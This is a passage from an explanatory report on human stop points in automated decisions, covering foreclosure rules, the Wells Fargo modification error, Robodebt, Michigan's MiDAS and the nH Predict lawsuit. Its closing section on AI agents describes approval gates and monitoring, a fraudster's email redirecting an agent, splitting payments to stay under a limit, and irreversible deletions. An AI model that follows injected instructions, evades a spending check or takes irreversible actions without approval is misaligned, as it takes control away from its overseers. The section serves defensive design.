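If an outside agency makes the phone calls, the lender may be the last to hear that something is wrong. Duffus and May recommend contracts that require a vendor to report complaints that suggest a fault in its AI. The lender also needs the right to stop the calls, since a report of forty complaints won't help much if the agency can finish its campaign anyway.

American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reports a survey in which about 34% of respondents felt least prepared to shut a model down and about 38% felt least prepared to report its failure. The headline overstates this result. Each respondent picked one weakest area, so the combined 72% doesn't show how many banks lack shutdown procedures. The result is still a reason for a bank to test its own arrangements.

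Repossession is faster than a lawsuit. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* the Supreme Court required a hearing before a sheriff took someone's stove, but in most states a private lender can have a car towed after a default without going to court, provided nobody breaches the peace. Until the lender sells the car, the borrower can usually get it back by paying the whole debt and the costs, but someone who couldn't manage the monthly payment can seldom do that. If she drives to work, she may lose her job within days, so the tow itself can do irreversible harm.

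Wells Fargo repossessed some cars after the borrower had made a payment or reached an agreement to prevent it, according to the CFPB. The bank was providing more than $246 million for harm related to repossessions on nearly 850,000 accounts, which also covers lesser failures such as missing legal notices. A check on the morning of the tow would have caught a payment the bank had recorded correctly. The tow driver could call a dispatcher at the lender, who would look for a payment, an agreement or a note from a clerk, and authorise the tow only if she found none. She would still miss a payment that had gone to the wrong account, so the driver should call again if the borrower comes out with a receipt.

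### A legal hold before the sale

The US federal rule 12 CFR 1024.41 puts a hold on foreclosure before it becomes irreversible. The rule was last amended in May 2025 and was still in eCFR's *Mortgage Servicing*, the online edition of the regulations, on 4 June 2026.

A servicer can't normally make the first notice or court filing in a foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind. If she submits a complete application for help before that first notice or filing, the servicer can't proceed with it until it has dealt with the application. If she applies later, but more than 37 days before the sale, the servicer can't ask a court for a judgment or order of sale, or hold the auction. In both cases, the hold ends if the servicer refuses her and no appeal remains, if she turns down everything it offers, or if she breaks an agreement they made.

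How much protection she gets after the first filing depends on how many days remain before the sale when she completes her application:

| Days before the sale | Can the sale go ahead while the servicer considers her application? | Can she appeal a refused modification under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | No | Yes, within 14 days |
| 38 to 89 | No | No |
| 37 or fewer | Yes | No |

The servicer has 30 days to decide on an application. A borrower who is refused has 14 days to appeal, and the servicer then has another 30 days to decide the appeal, which different staff must review. The whole process can take 74 days, which explains why borrowers have a right to appeal only if they applied at least 90 days before the sale. Someone who applies 38 days before the sale could be wrongly refused eight days before it and have no right under the rule to a second review.

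This hold has a great advantage over most arrangements a servicer might invent because it begins automatically when the borrower completes her application. She doesn't have to convince a manager that the software may be wrong. The sale has to wait even if the servicer loses her file, and she can sue a servicer that breaks the rule.

But the hold ends once the servicer answers, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose the invented borrower misses payments on the first of January, February and March and completes her application on 15 March. The software rejects it on 2 April, giving her income as the reason. She doesn't notice the error, and her time to appeal runs out on 16 April. The law firm files for foreclosure on 2 May, thirty days after the refusal and 121 days after her first missed payment. She will lose her house even though the servicer has met every deadline.

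If the borrower notices the mistake in June, a second application won't restart the hold on foreclosure, because the servicer has to go through the process only once while she remains behind on her payments. The rule also doesn't entitle anyone to a loan modification. Small servicers have to observe the 120-day wait but are exempt from most of the other requirements, and the procedures cover only a borrower's main home.

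The rule does require servicers to have procedures for assigning staff to a borrower by the time she is 45 days behind, so that she can reach someone by telephone. Those staff must explain her options, tell her about deadlines, retrieve her documents and pass them to the people who evaluate her application, but the rule doesn't list stopping a sale among their duties. A borrower can have a helpful contact who knows about the lost overtime but has to ask someone else to call off the auction. The servicer could close this gap by letting the same staff put a hold on the sale.

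Washington State's servicing rules, as published by the state legislature, go further. They require a servicer to give homeowners ten business days to fix an incomplete application, and to stop a foreclosure from advancing once it has a complete one, subject to conditions. Under a 2024 CFPB proposal, a request for help would be enough to start the federal hold, and the servicer would have to promptly instruct its lawyers not to advance the case. frtracker.app (2026), a site that follows federal rules, listed this as a proposal in February, and the June text of the regulations still requires a complete application.

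### The Wells Fargo calculation error

Wells Fargo used a tool to calculate whether borrowers qualified for a loan modification or repayment plan under the rules of government programmes and investors such as Fannie Mae. For some borrowers, the tool used a figure for foreclosure lawyers' fees that was too high. In a hypothetical case, it adds $6,000 in legal fees to a debt instead of $2,000, which raises the monthly payment slightly, and the payment then exceeds what the tool calculates the borrower can afford. Wells Fargo (2018) stated in a quarterly report that it never charged customers the incorrect fees.

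The error lasted about eight years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2010 | Start of the period the bank later identified |
| Late 2013 | The bank learns of the problem and concludes that it hasn't cost anyone a modification |
| October 2015 | The bank corrects the error it found first, according to its own filings |
| March 2018 | The bank finds that it hasn't fixed the fee calculation |
| April 2018 | New controls take effect |
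| August 2018 | The bank discloses more than 600 wrongful denials and about 400 foreclosures |
| November 2018 | It raises the totals to about 870 and 545 |
| December 2022 | The CFPB puts the number of affected accounts at about 3,200 |

The account of events in 2013 and March 2018 comes from the CFPB's order, which Wells Fargo accepted without admitting or denying the findings. A class action described in *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, alleged that the bank knew of the error in 2015 and kept it quiet for nearly three years. According to the CFPB, the bank had known of the problem since 2013 but believed for much of that time that the error was harmless.

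The 545 completed foreclosures are the best available count of homes lost, but the bank described its figures as approximate and subject to final validation. Fortune (2018) noted that the count had risen by well over 100 since the first disclosure. The CFPB's later total of 3,200 covers all accounts with an incorrect result, including wrongful foreclosures, so it isn't a count of homes lost.

Wells Fargo initially set aside $8 million, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. That was at most about $13,000 for each borrower known at the time. By 2022 it was paying about $77.2 million, an average of $24,000 per account. It also offered free mediation, but it didn't offer to return the houses, which it generally couldn't have done after an auction.

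IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports the bank's position that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. Even on easier terms, some of these borrowers would have fallen behind again and lost their homes a year later. But nobody can now tell which ones, because the bank never offered them those terms.

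### What could have stopped it

The people who decided in 2013 that the error was harmless probably had the best opportunity to intervene, though this is an inference because the CFPB's account doesn't identify them. Someone at the bank knew that a figure in the tool was wrong and that the tool was turning people down. A manager with the authority to stop a sale could have told the lawyers to postpone foreclosure sales for borrowers the tool had refused, while staff recalculated each result with the right fees. If no result had changed, the bank would have lost a few weeks.

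If the 545 foreclosures were spread evenly over the period, about 290 came after 2013. The true number was probably lower, because foreclosures were more common in the years just after the financial crisis. Even so, the bank needed a rule to hold sales whenever it knew of an error in any figure the tool used to refuse people, without waiting for proof of harm.

After the attempted repair, someone who hadn't worked on it could also have run the new version on files known to contain a wrong fee and checked the results by hand. That test would probably have taken days, and the bank kept refusing qualified borrowers until 2018.

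A weekly sample of refusals might well have missed the error. The 870 cases come to about nine a month. If the bank refused 3,000 borrowers a month (an invented figure), 0.3% of refusals were wrong, and a weekly sample of 50 would contain one wrong refusal about every seven weeks. An alarm set at four errors a week would almost never go off. But the fee was presumably also too high in many files where it didn't change the result, so a clerk who compared the tool's fee with the law firm's invoice, instead of checking whether the refusal was right, could have found the error in her first week.

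Requiring an underwriter's approval would have helped little if the underwriter saw only the tool's result. An appeal had the same weakness, because a second employee using the same tool would have got the same answer. Borrowers couldn't spot the mistake from their bills because the bank never billed them the incorrect fee. The lawyers who charged the actual fees may have been best placed to recognise the error, but as far as anyone can tell, nobody showed them the calculation.

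The CFPB's order describes another error that a review of refusals would have missed. From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo failed to offer loan modifications to about 190 borrowers because its records listed them as dead. The bank should have made these offers without an application, so there was no refusal to review or appeal. A program that looked for recent payments or phone calls from borrowers listed as dead might have found some of them.

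### The case for leaving people out

Lenders have good reasons to automate. Software can answer an application in seconds, costs almost nothing per case, and gives two applicants with the same data the same answer. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and in the European experiment with bankers and recruiters, they discriminated slightly even without AI advice.

Speed is a strong argument for automating decisions at the start of a loan. The home buyer with a 5 June deadline could lose the house to delay if her lender sends every application to an underwriter. Software should approve the straightforward cases at once and refuse the others provisionally, so the underwriter has time to call. PwC (2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 American consumers, similarly advises lenders to speed up the early steps and slow down at the "moment of truth".

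An hour spent checking the file before a foreclosure adds no noticeable delay, because the servicer has already waited at least 120 days and the legal process may take many months more. Delay matters more in a repossession, because a car loses value and its driver may hide it, but a five-minute call from the tow truck is too short for either to happen.

Cost is another reason to automate early decisions and have people review late ones. At $40 per review, the lender with 12,000 daily applications would spend $480,000 a day. A servicer that holds 40 auctions a month would spend $1,600 a month, and could afford a much better review. The gate formula also favours human review at foreclosure, because there are few cases and the losses are very large.

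Consistency helps most after someone has found a mistake. Wells Fargo could search its records for every borrower whose result depended on the wrong fee, which it couldn't have done if hundreds of underwriters had each made their own mistakes. But until someone found the error, the tool repeated it in file after file. Consistency is therefore a good reason to let software do the arithmetic, but it doesn't remove the need for a person who can halt it.

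Adding human reviewers doesn't guarantee gentler treatment. Until October 2016, Wells Fargo used software to flag possibly fraudulent deposits, and employees reviewed the flagged accounts. They usually froze all of the customer's accounts, on average for at least two weeks, when holding only the suspect deposit might have been enough. This affected more than a million customers, and the bank was providing them over $160 million. The employees needed the narrower power to hold individual deposits, which the bank later gave them.

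### A stop plan for the foreclosure step

Duffus and May argue that a kill switch exists only on paper if management won't use it for fear of stopping essential work. This problem is easier to avoid in foreclosure than in most areas, because the servicer can put every sale on hold and still take payments and approve loan modifications.

This plan is for the invented servicer and assumes that the law firm can postpone a sale with a day's notice. If a judge has to approve the postponement, the servicer must set the deadline earlier.

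| | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| Loss to prevent | A borrower who qualifies for help loses her home |
| Point of no return | The start of the auction |
| Stop authority | The head of default servicing, or her deputy if she is away; the head of compliance can also stop any sale |
| Who may place a hold | Any employee, including the borrower's assigned contact, and the law firm |
| Before the first filing | An underwriter who took no part in the refusal recalculates the result from current payslips and the law firm's invoices, and signs it |
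| Before the sale | By noon on the previous working day, the head of default servicing confirms in writing that the sale may go ahead |
| If nobody confirms | The law firm postpones the sale |
| Triggers for one file | An unanswered application, appeal or complaint; a payment or agreement since the referral; income that differs by more than 10% from the wages reaching the borrower's account |
| Triggers for all affected files | A known error in any figure used to refuse borrowers, even if nobody has shown that it changed a result; four errors in the weekly sample of 50 |
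| What a halt must reach | New refusals, the thirty-day clocks, referrals, the law firm's filings and scheduled auctions |
| What continues | Payments, approvals and calls from borrowers |
| What to keep | The original calculation, each hold and its reason, and the law firm's written confirmations |
| Restart | Someone who didn't make the repair tests it on every file known to be wrong; the heads of default servicing and compliance both sign |
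| Drill | Twice a year, with a fictitious borrower, including one drill in which nobody answers |

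## Public benefits and health coverage

The 120-day wait before a foreclosure gives a borrower some time to find a mistake. Someone who lives on unemployment benefits may run out of money within a week of a missed payment, and a stroke patient may get two days' notice that her insurer will stop paying for her nursing home. Even a successful appeal may come too late for either. The Australian government, the state of Michigan and the largest American health insurer have used software in processes that took money or care from people in this position. The reason no one stepped in sooner was different each time, and in the insurer's case it is still in dispute.

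### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians who work while on welfare report their earnings every fortnight, and the law ties each payment to what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office often has only a total for the year. From July 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government spread that total evenly across the year, compared the result with what people had reported, and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023.

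Suppose, to simplify the rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing and is entitled to the full $500. Her income for the year is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight when spread over all 26. On that figure, each benefit payment should have been

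$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.

The software therefore finds that she received $450 too much 13 times, and she gets a demand for $5,850. She owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefits often work irregular shifts or have just lost a job, so averaging was a particularly bad method for them.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into discrepancies and could ask an employer for payslips. The new system left recipients to explain discrepancies online and used the average if they didn't reply. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. By late 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

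Some recipients had to account for a job they had left six years earlier. If the employer had closed and the payslips were gone, the best evidence against the debt had disappeared before the notice arrived.

The government could also collect a debt before anyone had checked the amount. Deanna Amato discovered in 2019 that it had taken her tax refund towards a debt of more than A$2,500. After she sued, officials obtained her actual fortnightly pay and found that she owed less than A$2.

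### Warnings that changed nothing

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, wrote to warn the head of her department that it was demanding money people didn't owe.

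That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, began ruling that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions of this kind and several inquiries by oversight agencies. Unlike Taylor, Carney could override debts one at a time, but neither of them could halt the scheme.

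The senior officials and ministers in charge of Robodebt could have stopped it at any time. In August 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that income averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. Fifteen months later, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging was unlawful, the government stopped relying on it alone. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

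These officials had the authority, the evidence and plenty of time to stop Robodebt, so they mainly lacked the willingness. The government had introduced it as a budget measure, and anyone who stopped it would have had to tell a minister that the savings didn't exist. Formally naming one of them as the person who could stop it would probably have changed little. Someone outside the departments might have acted sooner, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017, could only make recommendations.

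The government later reduced all the averaged debts to zero and settled a class action, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Refunds could replace the money, but the inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A check meant to prevent such harm has to happen before the notice goes out.

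### Fraud findings without a reader

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to make fraud decisions without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, on cases that went back as far as 2007. MiDAS compared claimants' reported earnings with their employers' figures. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she had stopped checking when she found work. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system could record fraud by default. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 plus interest.

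A mismatch could have an innocent cause. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, which didn't match her employer's figures, and MiDAS recorded fraud. She took a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

The agency could take tax refunds and part of a person's wages without going to court first. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the state auditor found that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). For someone who never saw the notice, the decision became irreversible in practice when those 30 days ended, because nobody was due to review the file again before the agency collected.

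The state rechecked 22,427 of the fully automated findings and found that 93% were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

The gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. But in 72% of the second group's reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages, much as Robodebt did. An employee who compares a weekly report with an average finds the same false discrepancy that the software flags, so those employees needed better evidence more than they needed the power to say no.

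In the fully automated cases, no employee was responsible for approving findings, so the last person able to act was whoever could switch the automation off. The agency took 22 months to switch it off. It maintained that trained staff made every finding from August 2015 on, but a lawyer for workers told Michigan Public (2016) the following spring that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

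The final review covered more than 62,000 people who had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of their cases and promised to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). In a lawsuit led by claimant Grant Bauserman, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing began with the seizure of the money, not with the fraud notice. In 2022 it allowed the claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. They received a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

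### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide its benefits. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care for the group's plans. It uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long she will need to stay.

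Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to his family's complaint, as described in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, his insurer ended coverage about two and a half weeks after his therapy began, although a therapist had noted that his muscles were still weak. His appeal failed, and he stayed in care for about another year, until his death, at a cost of roughly $150,000.

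The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. It also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients may have had unusually strong cases.

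Better figures exist for a different decision, the initial one about whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report from the HHS inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. They won 97% of appeals of naviHealth's denials. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 171 were overturned on appeal and about 820 were never appealed. Some reversals may have depended on medical records that the first reviewer never received.

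These figures don't measure nH Predict's accuracy. They cover admissions rather than ended stays, and the company says its care coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's reply. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that a patient still needs care, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who decides under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help choose when to review each case.

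Even on this account, the software can influence who loses coverage. A patient with an early review date could be refused coverage sooner than one with a later date. The early date does no harm if the physician recognises that the patient still needs care, so the case depends a good deal on how carefully the physicians read the files.

In February 2025 a judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue the claim that the company broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, 2026). She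 also ordered the company to produce records on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines care coordinators and medical directors.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the central allegations. No court had certified the case as a class action by then, and the plaintiffs had until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota. No court has decided whether the software made the decisions.

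Medicare patients generally get at least two days' written notice before coverage of a nursing stay ends. To get a fast independent review, the patient must ask by noon on the day before the cutoff. This in effect gives the patient a chance to veto the decision, but she may be confused, exhausted or unable to hold a telephone. If her family can pay, she can stay, and the insurer can refund the money later. Otherwise she goes home, where a fall may cause injuries that a later ruling can't undo.

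### Time to read before signing

Federal rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's denial on medical grounds. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar rule to state-regulated health plans and insurers. Under that law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The law probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials even in part. An Arizona law requires a medical director to personally review each denial using independent medical judgment.

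These laws require a person to sign off on refusals but let approvals go out automatically, which is sensible. But California's law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases a clinician may sign in a day.

Doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a ProPublica investigation cited in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna replied that the process covered low-cost tests and took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anybody care. A quick review is easier to defend after treatment, since the patient can appeal the bill, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a file.

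The UnitedHealth figures allow more time for a real review. About 122 medical directors work for naviHealth, along with 1,500 coordinators who handle continuing stays. If each coordinator referred one case a day and each director spent six hours a day on these cases, each case would get 29 minutes. With three referrals a day from each coordinator, each case would get less than ten minutes, and the directors have other cases too. Whether that is enough depends on the number of referrals and on whether a director reads the patient's records or only a summary.

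A regulator could check whether clinicians review files before denying them, without questioning their medical judgment, by requiring insurers to report how long each file was open before the denial. A clinician can leave a file open without reading it, so the regulator would also have to reread a sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed.

Since January 2026, a federal pilot called WISeR has used AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare in six states. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), the government says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the pilot denies too much care. It sued in March for records of how the pilot works.

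### What was missing

| | Point of no return | Last person able to act | Missing element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The debt notice, for the worst personal harm; the first deduction, for people short of money | A senior official or minister | Willingness |
| MiDAS | The end of the appeal period, before the seizure | Nobody in a fully automated case; the agency's management for the whole system | Authority in single cases; evidence where staff relied on averaged wages |
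| nH Predict | The patient's departure from the facility | The medical director, or an independent reviewer if the patient appeals | Disputed: time or willingness if the allegations are true, nothing if the insurer is right |

Naming a person would have helped most in Michigan. An employee who had to approve each seizure and could see weekly wages would have had a good chance of noticing that most of the findings were wrong. In Australia, an employee with that role could have stopped individual debts, but her superiors wanted more debts and had already removed the staff who checked them. Stopping the whole scheme required somebody whose career didn't depend on the savings. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, the insurer already has a named physician for each denial, and it needs to give those physicians more time and protect staff who disagree with a prediction.

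### Payments and recoveries

The usual objection is that holding every suspicious case delays payments to honest people and lets fraud through. Michigan had both problems during the pandemic. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5 billion to fraudulent claims, according to the Detroit Free Press. Yet in December 2022 the agency still had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. Many of those claims were probably fraudulent, but an honest claimant among them could have been waiting for two years.

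The objection is weakest against a hold on recovering old debts. The money is already gone, so a hold lets no new fraud through. Suppose the state waits three months to collect the $5,850 from the earlier example. At 5% interest, the delay costs it about $73, and a review might cost another $40. If a wrongful seizure does $2,000 in harm, the hold is worthwhile when more than about 6% of the debts are wrong, and Michigan reversed 70%. A few debtors may move away or go bankrupt during the hold, but the state can usually still take a later tax refund.

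Stopping a payment that somebody already lives on may itself cause irreversible harm. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, and that reasoning favours continuing the payment until a person has decided whether to stop it.

The objection is strongest for the first payment on a new claim, since a criminal using a stolen identity will disappear with the money. Suppose a claim pays $400 a week, a check takes two weeks, and 30% of flagged claims are fraudulent. Paying during the check loses an average of 0.3 × $800 = $240 per flagged claim. Holding the money prevents that loss but makes the other 70% wait. Holding is therefore better only if two weeks without income does an honest claimant less than about $343 of harm ($240 ÷ 0.7), and a missed rent payment could easily do more.

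If forty claims name the same bank account and 95% of such claims are fraudulent, the figure rises to $15,200, and the agency should hold them all. It should still limit each hold to two weeks, then make the first payment unless an employee has found a reason to refuse the claim.

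## AI agents that act through software

Robodebt's software made the same calculation for everyone, so an official who understood it could have predicted what it would do. But an AI agent chooses its steps as it works. If the hypothetical wholesaler asks an agent to clear the month's invoices, the agent might read emails, look up suppliers, change a bank account number and send money, in an order nobody specified beforehand. It could finish before anyone in the accounts department notices.

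### Where text becomes an action

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To pay one of a wholesaler's suppliers, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and gives details such as the amount, $4,200, and an account number. A separate program reads the request and carries it out using the wholesaler's access key for the bank. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this program the harness and explains that it determines which actions the agent can take.

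An approval gate belongs in the harness, or between the harness and the bank. The wholesaler could instead instruct the model to ask before paying anyone more than $1,000, and the model would usually comply. But the instruction is only text in the model's input, so the model may lose it during a long task or follow a conflicting instruction in a fraudster's email. If the program that holds the bank key requires approval for these payments, a mistake by the model can't send the money without it.

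This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. The wholesaler should store the key where only the gate can read it and give the agent its own account instead of an employee's login.

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a similar separation for a whole company in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. Their policy program looks at who is acting, what the action is, what it affects and the circumstances, then returns a decision and any duties attached to it, such as getting a person's approval or keeping a record. They work for a company that builds agent software, so they have an interest in the design, but keeping the rules out of the model makes sense regardless.

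### One payment through the gate

Suppose the agent wants to pay a supplier whose bank details changed last week.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Propose | The model requests a payment of $4,200 |
| Classify | The gate's rules treat any payment to a recently changed account as irreversible |
| Hold | The gate stores the request and sends nothing to the bank |
| Show | The finance manager sees the supplier, the amount, the old and new account numbers, and when the money would leave |
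| Decide | She approves or rejects the payment, and if she does neither by 16:00, the request expires |
| Execute | The gate sends the payment she approved, once |
| Log | The gate records the request, the rule that held it, her decision and the bank's reply |

The approval gate should show the reviewer the account numbers from the payment request and the supplier records. If it shows only the model's summary, she may read "routine supplier payment" and not learn that the account has changed.

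The finance manager's approval must also apply only to this payment. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes one way to ensure that. The gate rewrites each request in a standard form, so the order of its fields doesn't matter. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the request's content changes. The program that carries out the request accepts only a signed authorisation for that hash. If the agent raises the payment to $42,000 after she approves it, the authorisation no longer matches. The authorisation also records the version of the rules and the state of the system, so it fails if someone has since tightened the rules. If the gate breaks down or can't find a rule, it refuses the action or leaves it for a person to decide.

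Checks like these needn't slow an agent down. In Fatmi's tests, a typical decision at the gate took about 2 milliseconds, not counting any wait for a person. He also sent a million copies of one request through 64 processes at once, and the action never ran twice. That would help the wholesaler, since a program that retries after an error could otherwise pay a supplier twice.

Fatmi's company makes Faramesh, and he ran the tests on a single computer. His figures are also not quite consistent. He reports that none of the listed attempts to get around the gate succeeded, but his measure of coverage, which subtracts actions that ran without a valid authorisation, was 99.93% in normal operation. Taken literally, that means seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced deliberately, and he may be right. At the same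 rate, a wholesaler making 2,000 payments a day would make one or two unauthorised payments daily, so it should ask to see the details.

A gate can't check whether a payment is a good idea, and Fatmi deliberately leaves that question out. If the finance manager approves a payment to the fraudster's account, the gate will send it exactly as she approved it.

### When an agent should ask

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in an hour, most of them harmless searches. One rule for choosing which to hold is that the agent must ask a person if

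predicted success < a minimum, or the action is irreversible, or cost > a budget.

Cost is the easiest to check, because the harness can add up the payments. The budget has to limit total spending as well as the cost of each action. With a limit of $1,000 per payment and no overall limit, an agent could settle a $5,000 invoice in ten payments of $500 without anyone's approval.

Predicted success is less reliable, especially when the model makes the prediction. An agent that has confused two suppliers with similar names may correctly predict, with high confidence, that a payment will go through, but the money will go to the wrong supplier.

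The rule is weakest on irreversibility, because a request often doesn't show whether its effects can be undone. A command to delete a table is harmless on a test copy and disastrous on the live database. Deleting a file matters little if last night's backup worked, but the agent may have no way to check. The wholesaler's operations staff know these things, so the wholesaler asked them when it listed its own steps.

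Irreversible actions are also rare, which makes them hard to pick out without many false alarms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that about 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible. Anthropic used a model to classify them, so the estimate depends on the very ability in question. Suppose the figure is right and a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 80 are irreversible:

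| | Cautious classifier | Very cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions it recognises | 90% | 99% |
| Harmless actions it holds by mistake | 2% | 10% |
| Requests a person must read each day | 270 | 1,071 |
| Irreversible actions that go ahead unread | 8 | 1 |

These error rates are invented. If each request takes two minutes to read, the first classifier creates nine hours of reading a day and the second creates nearly 36. Almost three-quarters of the requests in the first column are harmless.

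The company can do better by classifying tools in advance. Payments, deletions and emails to outsiders would count as irreversible unless the operations staff had listed an exception, and so would any unclassified tool. This rule is crude and will delay some harmless actions, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgment during a task, and the staff can correct mistakes in the list.

An organization can also make more of an agent's actions reversible. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends that agents plan and track work but leave critical tasks, such as deleting dormant accounts, to an ordinary script with fixed steps. The script can save an "undo file" that records the original state. CJ Combs, a consultant, describes another method he used for a cleaning company whose agent updates job records. New records first go into a temporary store, so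 an employee can step in before the agent overwrites a good one. Neither method can recover money or an email once it has been sent, so those actions still need human approval first.

### Approving without reading

Someone who approves sixty harmless requests in a morning may approve the sixty-first without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. This rate is consistent with fatigue, but like the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with their risk tool, it doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes people caught.

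In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from an approval gate towards a veto window, perhaps because they were tired of clicking or had come to trust the agent. This can be sensible for editing code, since a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It would be a poor choice for the wholesaler's payments, where an interruption two seconds late would not stop the payment.

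The wholesaler could reduce the finance manager's clicking while still requiring her approval before payments go out. She might approve forty small payments to familiar accounts as one batch and review each payment to a changed account separately. The wholesaler could also plant a few false requests each month, as the servicer does with wrong incomes, to find out how many she catches.

### The Replit database

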